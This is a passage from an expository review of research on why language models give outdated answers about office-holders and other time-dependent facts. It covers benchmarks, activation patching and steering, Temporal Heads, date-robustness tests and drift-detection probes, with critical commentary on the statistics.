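s(a, x) = (1/n) Σ log P(a_i | x, a_1, …, a_(i−1)), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here x is the prompt and a_i is the i-th of the answer's n tokens. Without the average, long names would nearly always score lower than short ones. But averaging can favour long names. If a model gives a two-token name and a four-token name a total probability of 0.001 each, the longer name scores higher, at −1.73 against −3.45.

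#### From Wikidata to 8,746 handovers

The facts come from five Wikidata relations: head of government (3,583 records), head coach (2,391), chairperson (2,381), chief executive (208) and head of state (183). Hossain and colleagues sorted each post's holders by start date and took every pair of consecutive holders as a possible record. They kept a pair only if the handover fell between 2010 and 2024 and the pair passed four automatic checks:

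- The older term ends within 60 days of the start of the newer one, which excludes long vacancies and long overlaps.
- The older holder served for at least 180 days, long enough to appear in training text.
- The two holders are different people, and the relation allows only one holder at a time.
- Both people have an English name in Wikidata.

France's handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in May 2012 passes all four checks. Canada's Stephen Harper fails the third because he appears as his own successor after each re-election. Hossain and colleagues use "verified" to mean only that a record passes these checks. They drew a sample of 200 records for people to inspect but have not yet reported how many are correct.

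Each record has a plain prompt, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The date falls within the newer holder's term. The four models tested were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All are base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions.

The newer of the two holders may also be out of date. Hollande left office in 2017, so a model from 2024 should answer the plain question with "Emmanuel Macron", but the comparison leaves him out. If the model ranks Macron first, Sarkozy second and Hollande third, Hossain and colleagues still record a preference for the outdated answer. If it then picks Hollande for 2013, they record a conflict, although it answered both questions correctly. A stricter version of the benchmark would use only the last handover before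 each model's effective cutoff.

#### The knowledge-recovery filter

To exclude facts that a model doesn't know, Hossain and colleagues kept a record for a model only if the newer answer's average log-probability under the dated prompt was at least −3. That threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. The filter kept 28.2% of the records for the smallest model and 66.1% for Llama.

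A name can pass this filter even if the model would almost never produce it. Suppose a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, because the first name is unlikely but makes the rest easy to predict. The average log-probability is about −2.4, which passes, but the model would write the full name less than once in a thousand attempts. The filter also doesn't check whether the name is tied to the subject. A famous politician's name may score well even after a question about the wrong country. Asking the same question about other countries would reveal this.

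### How common the conflict is

With the plain prompt, the models preferred the older holder in 53.0% to 54.4% of all records. Choosing at random between the two names would give 50%, so the models have at most a slight overall preference for older answers.

Hossain and colleagues also report how often each model preferred the newer holder once the prompt had a date. Together with the conflict rates, these totals determine how the records divide among the four rows of the table at the start of this section (in percent of all 8,746 records):

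| Preferred holder, plain prompt → dated prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older → older | 50.6 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Older → newer (conflict) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Newer → newer | 45.1 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| Newer → older | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

For about nine in ten records, the models chose the same holder whatever the date. Given a date from the newer holder's term, they chose the newer holder in 47.5% to 50.5% of cases, which is no better than chance. So for most of these posts, there is little sign that the models know who held them when. A model could produce this pattern by always favouring the more familiar or the longer name.

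Conflicts account for only 4.5% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's outdated preferences and 13.5% of Llama's. In the remaining cases, either the model lacks the newer answer or the date cue fails to elicit it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Hossain and colleagues' main figure is the conflict rate among the records that pass the filter:

| Model | Records kept (%) | Conflicts among them | Conflict rate (%) |
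|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.2 | 101 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 248 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6 | 481 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 596 | 10.3 |

The rate depends on the threshold. For Llama, it is 13.9% with a stricter threshold of −2 and 8.7% with a looser one of −4. It also depends on how Hossain and colleagues chose the records, so they caution against reading it as the share of real users' questions affected.

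#### Is it more than noise?

Rewording a question can change which of two closely matched names a model ranks higher, even if the new wording adds no useful information. The last row of the four-way table roughly indicates how often this happens, because a date from the newer holder's term should never make the older holder more likely. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, such reversals are nearly as common as conflicts (1.9% and 2.4%), so most of its conflicts could be near ties that the rewording happened to shift toward the newer holder. In Llama, conflicts are more than twice as common as reversals (7.3% and 2.8%), which is harder to attribute to chance.

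The two models also share more conflicts than random noise can explain. Before filtering, Llama has 642 conflicts and Mistral has 524. If these were spread at random over the records, the models would share about 38, but they share 193. Some of this overlap may come from pairs of names that are close in any model.

Hossain and colleagues report that Llama and Mistral share 193 conflicts, five times as many as the two Qwen models share (38). They read this as a hint that similar training periods matter more than similar architecture. But the Qwen models have far fewer conflicts to share, and chance alone would give them about 8 in common. Both pairs therefore share about five times as many conflicts as chance would predict, so the difference in counts doesn't support that reading.

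Conflicts are most common for heads of state, with rates from 6.6% in the smallest model to 23.5% in Llama. The training text probably covers presidents better than club chairmen, and a model can only have a conflict about office holders it has learned. The high rate for heads of state therefore fits the idea that models sometimes give an outdated answer even though they have learned the newer one.

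### What the recovery rate adds

The abstract of *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* gives more emphasis to the finding that a short date prompt brings out the newer answer in 61% to 81% of conflict cases. Hossain and colleagues take this to show that the knowledge is present.

But the researchers selected these cases because a date brings out the newer answer, so the recovery rate with the original cue ("As of 2013, who was…") is 100% by definition. The 61% to 81% comes from a second wording, which puts "In 2013:" before the plain question, so it measures how often the effect survives a change of wording.

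The figure does not measure how often a model has the newer answer when it gives an outdated one, nor does it show that a date corrects most outdated answers. The date in the original cue changed only 4.5% to 13.5% of the models' outdated preferences.

Hossain and colleagues also tried instructing the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact. This instruction recovered 42% of the conflicts in the smallest model but only 15% to 28% in the others. One explanation is that the models don't connect "current" with any particular year. Another is that the newer holder often isn't the current one, so following the instruction would mean naming someone else.

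Two further prompts would make the recovery rate more informative. Adding a date from the older holder's term should leave the older answer in place, and adding a neutral opening such as "In short:" should change very little. If either prompt switched many conflict cases to the newer name, those cases would be near ties between the two names rather than evidence that the model stores dates.

### Changing the answer from inside the model

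Hossain and colleagues next looked for the preference in the residual stream. Using activation patching, they copied the vector at the prompt's last token from a run on the dated prompt into a run on the plain one. They patched one layer at a time and counted how often the preferred answer changed from the older holder to the newer one.

| Model | Layers | Best layer (numbered from 0) | Answers changed (%) | Layers within five points of the best |
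|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 23 | 72.3 | 22–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85.1 | 22–27 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 30 | 82.4 | 18–31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 31 | 81.6 | 23–31 |

The high success rates are less surprising than they look. The vector at the last token of the final layer determines the next token, so copying it from the dated run copies that run's prediction for the start of the name, whatever role time plays in the model. Llama's best layer is the final one. The patch can still fail there because the model scores the rest of the name in the context of the undated prompt.

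In all four models, patching has almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, then becomes effective within a few layers. This suggests that the date affects the last token only in the later layers, possibly through the attention heads that other researchers have linked to dated recall.

#### Steering along one direction

Patching copies a whole vector that belongs to one particular question. To test something more general, Hossain and colleagues averaged the change that the date produces over many conflict cases of the same relation:

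Δ = average of [h(q, c) − h(q)]

h′(q) = h(q) + αΔ

Here h(q) is the vector at the best patching layer for the plain question, h(q, c) is the vector for the dated one, and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding Δ should partly reproduce the effect of a date when the prompt has none. As a control, they added a vector of the same length in a random direction.

These are the shares of conflict cases in which each method made the newer answer win:

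| Model | "In 2013:" prompt (%) | Steering along Δ (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 62 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 38 | 31 |

Hossain and colleagues give the ranges in the last two columns as 29–62% and 18–31%. The gap is large in the Qwen models but only five percentage points in Mistral and seven in Llama, which have the most conflicts. The evidence that a specific direction carries the preference is therefore strong for Qwen but weak for Mistral and Llama.

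The random direction changes the preferred answer in up to 31% of the conflict cases, so the model's preference between the two answers must often have been weak to begin with.

A harder test would use a direction built without any selected pairs of plain and dated prompts. Hossain and colleagues came close to this by taking the average vector for plain questions where the model preferred the newer name and subtracting the average for conflict cases. On subjects not used to build the directions, this direction worked about as well as Δ, with no significant difference in any model.

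Steering also changes answers it should leave alone. On these new subjects, Δ corrected 36% of Llama's conflicts but changed the preferred name in 21.5% of other records. At Llama's conflict rate, 1,000 records would contain 73 conflicts, and steering would correct about 26 of them while changing about 200 of the other answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore present steering as a tool for analysis and recommend the date prompt for practical use.

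#### Why the best layer for patching isn't the best for steering

One might expect an edit to work best where patching does. Hossain and colleagues added the same Δ in an early layer instead, where patching changes no more than 9% of answers:

| Model | Steering at the best patching layer (%) | Steering at layer 2 or 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 45 |
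| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 36 |

On the new subjects, the early layer did at least as well in every model, although the difference is statistically significant only in Mistral.

Patching an early layer fails because the last token's vector does not yet contain much information about the date, so there is little to copy. The later layers then process the rest of the undated prompt as usual. Steering avoids this problem because Δ already contains the date's effect from a late layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a vector added in layer 2 can affect every later layer.

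Hossain and colleagues also measured how closely the date's effect on a single question resembles its average effect at the same layer. The cosine similarity is between 0.91 and 0.96 in early layers but only 0.36 to 0.51 at the best patching layer. The vector there is probably specific to the question, since it has to lead to Hollande in one case and to a football coach in another. Averaging over many questions loses the detail that a patch keeps.

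The change in layer 2 could also alter the answer in close cases by disrupting the model. Vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a change of normal size for layer 23 may be very large for layer 2. Hossain and colleagues tested a random direction only at the best patching layer. Running the same control in layer 2 would show whether the direction matters there.

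### Why a model can't be corrected automatically

All the steering results depend on knowing in advance which questions involve a conflict. Hossain and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by training a linear probe to predict, from the vector for the plain question, whether the model has a conflict. They put all of a subject's records in either the training data or the test data, so that no club appeared in both.

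The probe's AUROC was 0.47 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.66 for Mistral and 0.60 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. At the main threshold, it found 3% to 23% of the conflicts. When the researchers steered the models only on the questions it flagged, they corrected 3% to 8% of the conflicts, compared with 32% to 54% when they steered the models on every conflict.

An earlier version of the test allowed records of the same subject in both the training and test data. This gave higher AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69, but part of that performance came from recognising subjects.

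The failure could come from having too few examples, since the smallest model had only 123 conflicts for training. Conflict may also not be a distinct state of the model. Two answers can be close for many reasons, such as a recent handover, two equally famous people or two names of similar length, and these reasons may not produce a common pattern in the activations. The task also differs from that of Elbadry and colleagues' probe, which aims to detect temporal drift. In drift, the correct answer changed after the training cutoff, so the model can't have learned the newer one.

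### What models write when they are free to answer

Comparing the probabilities of two names doesn't show what a model would write, so Hossain and colleagues let the models continue the prompts freely for up to 25 tokens. They used the conflict cases from the test subjects. Each cell gives the share of responses with the newer name, then the share with the older one.

| Model | Cases | Plain prompt (%) | With "In 2013:" (%) |
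|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 | 21 / 10 | 15 / 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 0 / 7 | 15 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

The models rarely gave the outdated answer, even though the probabilities suggested they would. Most responses named someone else or no one, such as one stating that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. The date prompt produced the newer name in at most 15% of cases, although it had looked very effective before. In Qwen2.5-7B, it made the older name more common.

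Base models are bad at answering questions because they are trained only to continue text, so these results don't refute the comparison of probabilities. But the results mean the 61% to 81% can't be read as a share of corrected answers. The examples also confirm the problem with "newer" holders. One response counted as correct names Roberto De Zerbi as head coach of Shakhtar Donetsk, a post he left in 2022.

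#### Vietnam's provinces

Models trained to answer questions provide better evidence. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses a reform that changed thousands of facts in one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all its districts. The former province of Bình Dương, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. Official tables give the old and new answers for every place, and places the reform did not change serve as controls.

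Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen examined, at least 20 contained information about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of these 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Depending on the model, 14% to 100% of the answers named only the old province. Adding a post-reform date to the questions recovered up to 100% of the new answers.

This is a much clearer case of preference than in the base models, because the models wrote the answers themselves, the effect is large, and the newer answer is the current one. However, an old address contains names that the reform abolished or changed, so it can suggest that the user has the old map in mind. Someone who asks about a district that no longer exists might want the old province. The finding may therefore apply less to questions such as who leads a company, where the wording doesn't suggest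 an earlier date.

Phan and Nguyen also mention evolveQA, a 2025 dataset built from the update records of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves. Whether a model appears to know the newer fact can therefore depend on whether the question is multiple-choice or open.

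### When the newer answer is in the prompt

A model can also give an outdated answer when the newer one is in its prompt. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, turned TempLAMA's facts into questions, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and paired them with old versions of the subject's Wikipedia page. A player's page usually mentions several teams.

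Özer and Yıldız selected the questions that a model had answered correctly without any document. When the model was given the page version closest to the date in the question, it answered 80% to 85% of them correctly. With the latest version, which covers more years, it answered 76% to 78% correctly. The models therefore got some questions wrong after reading about alternative answers, although they had answered the same questions correctly without a document. Some of this loss may be ordinary variation between attempts. Özer and Yıldız don't report results for asking the same questions twice without a document.

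The model did better when it first extracted the relevant facts with their dates and then answered from this list. It got 90% to 92% of the same questions right. It also correctly answered 81% to 83% of the questions it had got wrong without a document, compared with 60% to 70% when it read a full page.

Stating the date can also help much less than it did for Vietnam's provinces. Wallat and colleagues (2026) built the WikiRecentChanges dataset from about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number that didn't, with passages written by a language model. According to Phan and Nguyen, telling the models the date and their own training cutoff brought mostly small gains.

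## How a date in the prompt selects an answer

Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date can make a model switch to a newer office-holder. For example, the right answer to the prompt "In 2009, the president of South Korea was" is Lee Myung-bak, who succeeded Roh Moo-hyun in February 2008. The year and the country are separate tokens, but the model predicts the name from the vector at the last token, so that vector must contain information about both.

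One possibility is a lookup. Attention copies the year to the tokens for South Korea, and later layers use the combined vector to retrieve Lee. Another is a filter, in which the country and the office bring up all three presidents, while the year separately favours names that are common in text about 2009. The log-probability of a name would then be roughly a sum:

log P(o | s, r, t) ≈ a(o, s, r) + b(o, t) + constant

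Here a measures how strongly the name o goes with the subject and relation, and b how strongly it goes with the year t. A filter can find Lee, but it works less well for Russia in 2009, when Dmitry Medvedev was president and his predecessor, Vladimir Putin, was prime minister, because both names go strongly with that year. A model could also combine the two methods.

### Circuits for dated and undated facts

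Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the attention heads that handle dates. Each attention module has several heads, and each head copies its own selection of information between tokens. Their main model, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

Park and colleagues treated the model as a graph. Its nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge connects a component to a later one that reads what it wrote. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find the circuit for a fact in year T, they scored each edge e by

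S(e, T) = log p(o_T | s, r, T) − log p_without e(o_T | s, r, T)

where o_T is the correct object for that year. A positive score means that removing the edge makes the correct answer less likely. They estimated these scores from gradients, using contrasting examples from years with a different answer, and dropped edges that scored below 0.1.

The dated circuits covered the clubs of two footballers, the presidents of two countries, the chief executives of two companies and the defence budgets of two countries, each in 1999, 2004 and 2009. The undated circuits covered the category an object belongs to, the colour of a fruit's inside, the number of sides of a shape and the value of Roman numerals. Shapes and numerals were included to check for heads that respond to any number.

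In Llama 2 7B Chat, head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18 appeared in almost every dated circuit and in no undated one. Both heads attend strongly to the year and the subject. Park and colleagues call these Temporal Heads. They found one such head in Qwen1.5 7B Chat (layer 17, head 15) and one in the smaller Phi-3 mini (layer 10, head 13). No head appeared only in the undated circuits.

However, the two sets of facts also differ in subject. The dated ones are mostly about people, countries and companies, while the undated ones are about fruit, shapes and numerals. A head that handles the names of office-holders could therefore be mistaken for a Temporal Head. A stricter comparison would also include prompts that put a date before a fact that stays the same ("In 2004, the capital of France was") and prompts about presidents without a date.

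The circuits are also incomplete. Park and colleagues scored how well each one reproduces the full model's behaviour, from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × exp(−d / |B|)

B is the full model's preference for the right object over a wrong one, and d is how far the circuit falls short of it. Another factor lowers the score if the circuit prefers the wrong object. Llama's dated circuits averaged 55, which corresponds to keeping about 40% of the full model's preference, while its undated circuits averaged 67.

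### Switching the heads off

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero. They then measured the probability of the correct object relative to the other candidates, such as the country's other presidents in the period. Each cell gives the result before and after this change, in percent, except for TriviaQA, a general quiz dataset, which is scored by F1.

| Facts | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen1.5 7B Chat | Phi-3 mini |
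|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
| Presidents | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
| Chief executives | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
| Highest-grossing films | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| Defence budgets | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
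| **All dated facts** | 29.7 → 25.6 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 26.0 |
| **Undated facts** | 61.8 → 61.7 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 59.8 → 60.6 |
| **TriviaQA** | 55.4 → 54.9 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Removing the heads has a modest effect on dated facts, though a much larger one than on undated facts or general questions. Llama still gives the right president 75.6% of the probability, so most of the date's influence must reach the answer by other routes. Films account for almost half of Llama's average loss. For GDP and inflation, Llama was close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven yearly figures even with the heads in place, so removing them could not lower its performance much.

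Phi-3 mini has the largest average loss, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Nearly all the loss comes from defence budgets, and without them the average would fall by only 0.7 points. The starting value of 73.7% is also surprising, since the two larger models scored 13.5% and 11.5%. Park and colleagues left Llama 3 8B out of the main analysis because their method didn't support its type of attention. A rougher search of that model found two candidate heads, in layers 18 and 23.

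### Events in place of years

If the heads respond to time and not just to digits, they should also matter when the prompt describes a year without naming it. Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" and built new circuits. The same heads appeared, but less strongly and sometimes below the 0.1 threshold. The new circuits also reproduced the model less well, scoring about 40 for presidents.

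This is some evidence that the heads respond to more than digits. But the new phrase still contains the word "year" and is in the same place in the sentence, which could be enough to activate them. Testing a phrase of the same form that doesn't identify a year would help rule this out.

### Correcting an answer through one head

In an editing experiment, Park and colleagues recorded a head's value vector, the information it reads from a token, in prompts whose dated answer the model knew. They averaged these vectors and added the result to the same head in a prompt that the model had answered wrongly:

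v_new = v + λ v_source

They added the vector at the last token of the date, with strengths λ of 1, 3 and 6. In one example, the answer changed from Putin to Medvedev. They repeated the procedure with every head in the model, and head 3 in layer 18 corrected the most answers. A head in layer 20 also corrected answers, although it had appeared in many of the dated circuits but not nearly all.

### Does a head store time or pass it on?

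An attention head could contribute to a dated answer by storing which names belong to which years, or just by carrying the year to other components that store this. Switching the head off doesn't show which it does, because the answer gets worse in both cases.

The editing experiment fits the second explanation better. One of the source prompts asks for South Korea's president in 2009. If none of the others was about Russia, the added vector is very unlikely to have contained Medvedev's name. It would have carried something like "2009", and the name would have come from elsewhere in the model. Putin was also prominent that year, so a simple filter doesn't easily explain the correction.

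Park and colleagues also corrupted parts of the prompt and restored the original vectors layer by layer. Restoring the subject together with the year recovered the right answer best, especially around layers 10 to 20. They conclude that the model treats a subject in a given year almost as a separate entity, which is how a lookup would work.

MLPs also represent time, according to Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*. They used transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a larger number of units:

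f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the imitation of its output. Most entries of f are zero for any given input, and the few active ones, called features, are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 responded to years in general, and about 40 responded to each particular year. Some reflected what happened in a period, such as one for the coronavirus pandemic. Several features in layer 14 responded to people, places and events from particular periods.

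When Govindan and colleagues reversed the 31 general features, the F1 agreement between Gemma's answers and its own dated answers for 2020 fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. But reversing the general features also moved some probability to names that were neither the dated nor the undated answer, so it did more than remove the effect of the date.

They also applied Park and colleagues' method to Gemma and found Temporal Heads only in layers 0, 2 and 7. The layer 14 features come later, which would make sense if heads pass the year to MLPs that respond to the period. But the transcoder method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't show what the heads contribute.

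A more direct test would copy one head's output from a question about Japan in 2009 into a question about South Korea in 2004. If the head only carries the year, the answer should change from Roh to Lee. If it stores names, a Japanese prime minister might become more likely. (Elbadry and colleagues patch year tokens in their study of drift.)

### Does the right date fit the answer best?

Park and colleagues tested only a few years for most facts. TimeStress, the dataset introduced in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, covers many dates for each fact. It contains 521,000 statements about 2,003 well-known facts from 86 Wikidata relations. Each fact was true for a single period that lasted more than three years and ended before 2021.

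A date is right if it falls entirely within the interval and wrong if it falls entirely outside. For Roh's presidency, 2005 is right and 2001 is wrong. The year 2003 is neither, because he took office in February. Unlike most tests, TimeStress keeps the answer fixed and varies the date. A model wins a match if

P(o | s, r, right date) > P(o | s, r, wrong date)

A model should give "Roh Moo-hyun" a higher probability after "In 2005, who was the president of South Korea?" than after the same question about 2001. Each such comparison is a match, and its two dates have the same precision (year, month or day). The win rate is the share of matches that the model wins, and a model is robust on a fact only if it wins every match for that fact.

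The top five of the 18 models tested won 72% to 83% of their matches, but they won every match for very few facts. The published version of *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* reports that the best model separated right from wrong dates perfectly for only 11% of the facts. The preprint, the source of the other figures here, gives 6% for all three precisions together and about 10% for years alone. The most robust model in the preprint was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B.

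This is a very strict standard. A typical fact has 11 right and 74 wrong dates, which makes hundreds of matches. If a model won each match with 99% probability, independently of the others, it would win 200 in a row only 13% of the time.

A model can also lose a match and still give the right answer. Suppose a model gives Roh 40% and Kim 30% for 2005, but Roh 42% and Kim 50% for 2001. It ranks the right president first in both years, yet it loses the match because Roh's probability is higher for 2001 than for 2005. TimeStress therefore measures how well a model matches dates to a known answer, not how often it answers dated questions correctly.

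#### Distance and precision

To compare short and long terms, *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* measures a date's distance from the validity interval as

α = (midpoint of the date − midpoint of the interval) / length of the interval

For Roh's five-year term, 2015 has an α of about 2. On average, the answer's probability is highest within the interval and falls gradually outside it. A model that had stored exact start and end dates would presumably show a sharper drop. The gradual decline fits a filter better, because a politician's name also appears in text from the years before and after the term.

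Some of the mistaken dates are far off. Among facts with a win rate of at least 95%, 28% of the wrong dates that beat a right one were at least one interval length from the midpoint, and 5% were at least four lengths away. The researchers stress that people who knew the fact wouldn't make such errors. But they sampled dates evenly up to five lengths from the midpoint, so about 89% of all the wrong dates sampled were at least one length away and 22% were at least four. The errors are therefore much more concentrated near the interval than the wrong dates sampled.

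The precision of the date also affects the answer, although it shouldn't. If Roh was president throughout 2005, he was also president on 15 March 2005. Yet when one of the five most robust models had a perfect record on a fact at one precision, it lacked one at another precision in 38% of cases. Some of these failures must be due to the strict standard, since a single lost match counts as a failure. Putting the statements in a chat format reduced the failures to 32%. Explaining in the prompt that years consist of months and days had a similar effect on plain text but added little in the chat format.

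### Questions without a date

The question "Who is the president of South Korea?" contains no year for an attention head to read, so the model has to supply the current year itself or answer without one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to measure which year models treat as current.

Verb tense and direct questions are two ways to estimate the year a model treats as current. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were", and after "In 2040 there", with "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The declarative current year is the model's average answer to ten different prompts that ask for the year directly.

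In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. This comparison is a little unfair because the perplexity method dates a model's knowledge of Wikipedia rather than its training text as a whole. RedPajama's use of tenses, for example, fits the year 2021, but its knowledge of Wikipedia can still best match the 2019 version.

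When asked directly, base versions of OLMo 2, an open model family, gave years that varied widely between prompts and averaged 2011 to 2016. After further training on example instructions and answers, they consistently gave 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the consistent answer to the years in those examples. When they added 200 to each year, the model gave 2223.

#### Two separate current years

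The two current years also seem to have different mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream at the year's last token affects the tense. Swapping the component along this direction between two prompts could turn "was" into "will", and this worked from layer 4 to layer 22. They found no mechanism for direct questions about the year that was consistent across wordings.

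The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply don't change together. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model with system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) stating a current year between 1900 and 2250. The trained model repeated the stated year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its tenses matched the target for only 1.7%. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, scored 100% and 53% on the same two measures. Editing the weights could change either year, but no edit changed both.

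Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether either year helps a model choose the current holder, using 18 recurring facts such as the latest Nobel Peace Prize winner and the most recently appointed British prime minister. They counted an answer as current if it was correct on any day in 2023, the cutoff year of the OLMo 2 models. The base models gave a current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. The instruction-trained versions declined to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time.

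The base models' tenses imply a current year of 2023 or 2024, but most of their answers date from earlier years. Representing the current year is therefore not enough for a model to select the current holder. This may help explain why Wallat and colleagues saw only small gains from telling models the date. However, the OLMo 2 models in this test have only one and seven billion parameters, and larger models may connect the year with the facts more reliably.

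Naming an event didn't reliably tell the models the year either. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense, although the 2026 games took place well after the models' cutoff. This is a reason to be cautious about Park and colleagues' test with the Athens Olympics, although they used other models and looked at facts instead of tenses.

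### Steering towards a year

A researcher can also supply the missing year through the model's activations. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) ran a short text such as "2015" through Llama 2 and recorded its activations in a chosen layer. They multiplied these by a constant, usually 4, and added the result to the same layer's activations at the start of an undated question. In some versions they also subtracted the activations for "recent", or made smaller additions in several layers.

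For questions about heads of government, the results were as follows (F1 out of 100):

| Model and target year | Undated question | Year in the question | Best steering result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 2010 | 18.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2020 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

Steering did slightly better than putting the year in the question, but the last column shows its best result across many layers and settings, which favours steering. On the full TAQA test set of Zhao and colleagues, with 2022 as the target, the 70B model scored 13.0 without a date, 16.0 with one and 19.1 with steering. Fine-tuning gave 17.7, but Govindan and colleagues could only run a lighter form of it on this model. The 13B model scored 13.7 with full fine-tuning and 12.9 with steering.

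The activations for "2015" contain nothing about any particular country, so the names must come from what the model already stores. The added vector acts much like a date in the prompt, so the similar scores are unsurprising.

Steering with individual features has been less successful. Govindan and colleagues (2026) multiplied Gemma's features for a given year by five. For 2020, this raised agreement with the dated answers from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question included the year. For 2024, it barely helped. They suggest that the edit was too broad, because it affected almost every token, and that words such as "current" in the question may have worked against it.

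The layer where the year is added also matters. In Llama 2 7B, adding it to a single layer worked in layers 4 to 14, but in higher layers the model went back to the answer it gives without a date. The Temporal Heads in the chat version of this model are in layers 15 and 18, so a year added much later could not affect them. These two findings match only approximately, because a year added in layer 15 could still affect the head in layer 18.

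## Can a probe tell that a stored fact is out of date?

Adding a year to a question only helps if the model has learned who held the post in that year. Llama 2's main training text ends in September 2022, so the model can't have learned from it that the football club Paris Saint-Germain replaced its coach, Christophe Galtier, with Luis Enrique in July 2023. Yet Elbadry and colleagues report that a linear probe on a model's activations can detect such temporal drift with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

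Such a probe must be using something other than the change itself. Sometimes a change is known in advance. Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, was in his second term in 2022 and couldn't run for a third in a row, so articles from before the cutoff could report that he would leave in January 2023. In other cases the probe could rely on how often a post changes hands and how much time has passed. If a post has a probability q of changing hands each year, the chance that it has changed k years after the cutoff is

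P(changed) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a football team has a 50% chance of changing its coach each year, which is plausible, a stored coach's name has a 75% chance of being out of date after two years. For a company's owner, with a 5% chance of changing each year, the figure is about 10%.

A model can estimate how long a fact will stay true from its wording alone. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to do this using dated Wikidata facts and news sentences that mention a duration, such as one about a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. Its predictions were within three years of the actual duration for 65% of the time-dependent facts in real search queries, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guesses the average.

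Zhang and Choi then lowered a question-answering system's confidence whenever the time since its training exceeded the predicted duration. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60% in two systems. BERT made its predictions without access to these systems' activations or any news of the changes, so a forecast alone can be a useful warning about drift.

### The five answer states

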